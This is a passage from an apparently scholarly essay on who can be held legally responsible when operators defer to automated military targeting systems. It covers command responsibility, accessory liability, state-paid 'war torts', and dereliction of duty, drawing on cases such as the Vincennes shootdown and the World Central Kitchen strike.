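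Buchan and Tsagourias had already proposed something similar for autonomous cyber weapons, which can choose targets inside a computer network after losing contact with the people who launched them. They argue that such a weapon works within a system of command and control much as a soldier does, although commanders control it by technical means.

Spadaro objects that control over a tool differs in kind from control over a person. A commander can withdraw an autonomous weapon from the battlefield or limit where it operates, but he can do that with any weapon, and this doesn't make the weapon his subordinate. He can't discipline a machine or send it for trial, although the law requires superiors to do both with soldiers who commit crimes. I find this convincing as a reading of the present law. The objection matters less here than in the debate about fully autonomous weapons, because a deference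 rule always involves a human subordinate. But that subordinate lacks a guilty mind, and calling the software a second subordinate doesn't supply one.

Buchan and Tsagourias argue that command responsibility requires only a wrongful act, such as an attack on civilians, whether or not the person who carried it out had a guilty mind. They point out that a commander must step in before a crime is complete, even if he does not know who is about to commit it. For example, a commander must stop a mentally impaired soldier who is about to shoot villagers, even though the soldier may not be guilty of any crime.

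Spadaro replies that impaired soldiers are exceptional, whereas a machine can never have a guilty mind. This reply is fair for machines but weaker for operators, because a misled operator, much like an impaired soldier, is a person who kills civilians without a guilty mind on a particular occasion. If a court accepted the argument for human subordinates only, it would remove the incentive to keep crews ignorant.

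Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a commander responsible for the crimes of his forces, so convicting him under it of a war crime that nobody intended would overstate what he did. Buchan and Tsagourias regard command responsibility as punishment for the commander's dereliction of duty, and on that view a court could convict and sentence him for dereliction. But the Statute contains no separate offence of dereliction, and according to Spadaro most scholars and judges think the superior is responsible for the subordinate's crime.

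Buchan and Tsagourias's argument also helps with commanders who inherit a rule. International courts have refused to hold a new commander liable for failing to punish crimes committed before he took command. Buchan and Tsagourias would still require him to deal with a faulty weapon once he learns about it. A prosecutor may not need to extend the law this way for a deference rule, because a commander who keeps the rule in force has himself decided to apply it to every later attack.

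Scharf and Bazzy's second proposal is to treat the system as a "digital co-perpetrator" and prosecute the people behind it as accessories. These people include commanders who "authorize and perpetuate deficient review procedures", which describes the issuing commander quite well. Scharf and Bazzy base this model on the International Criminal Court's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, as an accessory to an attack on the village of Bogoro. Katanga had supplied weapons, and the majority of the judges found that he knew what the attackers intended.

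The analogy lacks that finding. Katanga contributed to the crimes of a group that meant to kill civilians, but a targeting system has no intentions. Scharf and Bazzy would also hold liable people who "should have known" that they were enabling a system that bypassed legal safeguards, but the clause under which the Court convicted Katanga requires knowledge. Under existing law, a commander who knew that the reviewers under him were deliberately approving strikes on civilians could be an accessory. One who had merely set up a sloppy review could not, unless the judges interpreted the Statute very broadly. Article 22 rules this out by requiring them to construe the definition of a crime strictly and in the accused's favour.

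Scharf and Bazzy are right about the incentive they want to create. If liability depends only on what a person actually knew, anyone protecting their career has good reason to avoid learning how the system fails.

In *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, West (2024) sees less need for new doctrine. She argues that command responsibility and state responsibility are already sufficient, and that the main task is to give commanders predictable systems, proper training and discipline. Under her account of "appropriate care", commanders should make conscious decisions informed by how a system works and where they are using it. Leaving the report unread would fall below this standard of conduct, but her account doesn't make falling below it a war crime.

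### Making the state pay

Strict liability would make a person or a state liable for harm regardless of fault, which would remove the need to prove a guilty mind. This is hard to defend for prison sentences, because it would punish a commander who chose the best available rule as severely as one who ignored the report. Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability, partly because it would need a new treaty, and they fear that reopening the Geneva Conventions would let states weaken them.

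The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof would hold states liable. She wrote that it would be "unjust to hold commanders criminally liable" for an autonomous weapon's actions they can neither predict nor punish. In a 2016 article she proposed "war torts", a body of law under which states would pay for serious violations involving autonomous weapons even if no individual had acted with criminal intent. In later work she extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks.

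This approach suits the airliner case because the families would not have to prove what the operator believed or what the commander knew. International law already makes a state responsible for violations by its armed forces, and the Rome Statute does not change that. Victims mostly lack a court where they can bring a claim. In 1996, eight years after the USS Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability, but only after Iran had taken the case to the International Court of Justice. A Palestinian family with a claim over a Lavender strike has no comparable state to bring a case on its behalf.

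Compensation may also do little to change the rule requiring deference. Because the money comes from the treasury, the headquarters that issued the rule may never notice. A war-torts scheme could charge the cost to the service's own budget, which would give somebody there a reason to ask what had gone wrong, but it would not identify who had ignored the report.

Even this route is mostly closed to friendly aircrew. Since *Feres v. United States* in 1950, American courts have barred service members and their families from suing the government over deaths connected with military service.

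### Dereliction of duty and relief from command

Ordinary military law fits a careless rule best. Under Article 92 of the American military code, a person commits dereliction of duty if he had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed to perform it through wilfulness, neglect or culpable inefficiency. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the operator committed a crime, and the victims can be civilians or friendly aircrew.

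In the airfield case, the commander had a duty to train his crews and probably a duty to read safety reports about their main weapon. Being too busy to read them would be a poor defence. He would have a better defence if he had read the report and honestly misunderstood the statistics, because the American rules treat ineptitude differently from neglect.

In practice, prosecutors tend to charge dereliction against people who work much closer to the console than commanders or doctrine writers do. In April 1994 American fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The Air Force court-martialled only Captain Jim Wang, who had supervised the controllers aboard a radar aircraft. He was charged with dereliction and acquitted. After the USS John McCain collision in 2017, a chief petty officer pleaded guilty to dereliction over his sailors' poor training on the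 ship's steering system. That case held someone responsible for contributing to an operator's mistake, but he ranked far below whoever set the Navy's training standards.

A doctrine writer is harder to charge than a commander, because it is unclear what duty the writer has neglected once the manual is published. The Pentagon's directive requires periodic reviews, but these are the responsibility of the heads of the military departments, who are civilians and cannot be court-martialed.

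A senior officer can relieve a commander who has committed no offence, simply because he has lost confidence in him. Even senior commanders can be removed this way. In August 2017 the Navy removed Vice Admiral Joseph Aucoin, who led its Seventh Fleet, after a series of accidents that included the McCain collision. Relief is quick and makes other commanders pay attention, but it does not establish what the commander did wrong. It also falls on whoever is in command when the accident happens. That person may have inherited the rule a month earlier, and its author may have moved on or retired.

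James Kraska, a specialist in the law of war, proposes a broad concept of "command accountability" that includes administrative and other non-judicial measures as well as criminal liability. When a rule requires deference to a weapon system, this approach seems more promising than expanding the law of war crimes, because an armed force can match the measure to the fault. But the armed force would be judging itself, and the officers who decide on the measure may have approved the rule.

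### When an inquiry blames the doctrine

Inquiries often cite doctrine as a cause without identifying the people who wrote it. The published findings on Patriot, for example, listed firing doctrine and training among the causes but named no one who had written either.

There are respectable reasons for this. Safety investigators want witnesses to talk, so the American services keep safety inquiries separate from disciplinary ones and promise some witnesses confidentiality. An inquiry may also lack the authority to go further. A regional command can question a battery's crew more easily than another service's doctrine centre, and an ally can't compel either to answer. The manual usually carries the name of the office that approved it, so finding the person who drafted a paragraph or struck out a warning takes a separate investigation that nobody has asked for.

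Armed forces also find it easier to punish people for breaking procedures than for writing them. In April 2024 Israeli drones killed seven workers from the aid group World Central Kitchen in Gaza. In an unusually fast response, the Israeli military dismissed two officers within days and reprimanded three senior commanders, including the head of its Southern Command, saying that the strikes had violated its standard procedures. But when an operator follows a deference rule and people die, nobody has violated a procedure, because the operator did what the rule required and whoever wrote the rule had the authority to issue it.

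An armed force could change this by regulation. It could make one named officer responsible for each deference rule, along the lines Thompson proposes. It could also require that officer to record a decision on the rule within, say, 30 days of an adverse test report. An officer who missed the deadline would have neglected a specific duty, and a military prosecutor could prove that from the file, even if every operator had acted in good faith and no aircraft had yet been lost.
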